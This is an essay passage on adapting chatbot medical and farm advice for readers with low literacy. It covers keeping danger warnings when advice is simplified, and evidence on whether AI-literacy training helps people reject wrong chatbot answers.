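People need to understand a chatbot's advice before they can judge it, and simple language helps them do so. Current models can write simply when asked. *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance* (Casino, Martínez-Ballesté and Batista, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2 and Gemma 3 27B. Each model wrote 45 answers to one question about improving quality of life, for readers at three levels of literacy and five levels of emotional sensitivity. The answers usually matched the requested literacy level very closely.

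The models were worse at recognizing simple writing. When they reread their own answers, they often classified text written for people with very low literacy as normal. An operator should tell the model to write simply and have local people test the results, rather than rely on the model to judge whether an answer is easy enough.

Casino and colleagues didn't assess whether the advice was medically correct, and no patients read the answers. They found that answers for less literate readers were shorter, which suits a phone call but leaves less room for exceptions. More sympathetic answers were longer, so adding sympathy to a short reply could leave less room for more important information.

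Simplifying medical advice can remove an important warning. For a child with diarrhea, a chatbot might advise, "Give rehydration solution at home, but go to a clinic immediately if there is blood in the stool or the child cannot drink." Shortened to "Give rehydration solution at home," the advice is easier to remember and right for most children, but it could keep a very sick child away from the clinic. A safer version would use two short sentences and put the danger signs first: "If there is blood, or your child cannot drink, go to the clinic now. If not, give rehydration solution at home."

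The version that leaves out the warning would get a better readability score. To catch such omissions, a nurse could list the facts that every version must keep, and software could compare each simplified answer with the list. Digital Green's fact-by-fact scoring does something similar for farm advice. The check also has to cover how urgent the advice sounds, because in the HelpMum test a model changed advice to contact a clinic promptly into advice to mention the problem at the next visit.

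### Training people to use chatbots

People who know little about AI may benefit most from training. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people with lower AI literacy were more open to using AI because it seemed magical. One health worker in Uttar Pradesh similarly believed that a machine can never be wrong. But being open to AI doesn't necessarily mean following its mistakes, and Blanchard and colleagues note that researchers have yet to study the two together.

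Training might also help people ask better questions. In another study that Blanchard and colleagues review, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. On their own, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual sources. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, but the gap shows how much useful information can be lost when people use a capable chatbot.

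Even after long training, people can still be misled by wrong advice. In a trial summarized in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions some of them received, and these physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received suggestions without errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done even worse without the course.

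Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which short AI-literacy training did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. This fits results from Bihar, where an hour of media-literacy training had no average effect but a four-month school course did. Longer training may therefore be worth trying for chatbots, although recognizing a wrong dose takes different knowledge from recognizing a false rumor.

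The evaluations discussed earlier provide little evidence on whether training helps farmers, health workers and teachers reject wrong answers. For example, the 600-village trial of Farmer.Chat in Kenya will measure farmers' knowledge and practices, but its main outcomes do not include whether farmers reject wrong answers.

Knowledge is easier to measure, but it can make a course look more successful than it is. Suppose a course raises the share of farmers who know that chatbots make mistakes from 40% to 90%. If they still follow half of all wrong answers, as they did before, the course hasn't protected their crops. If they now follow half as many wrong answers but also half as many correct ones, it has mostly taught them to distrust the chatbot.

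An operator could test the effect of training by showing trained and untrained users a mix of right and wrong answers, asking which they would follow, and correcting the wrong ones before anyone leaves. Each session of the Rajasthan experiment took only about 55 minutes, including an interview. The researchers read the instructions aloud, so a similar test could include people who can't read, especially if they also heard the chatbot's answers.
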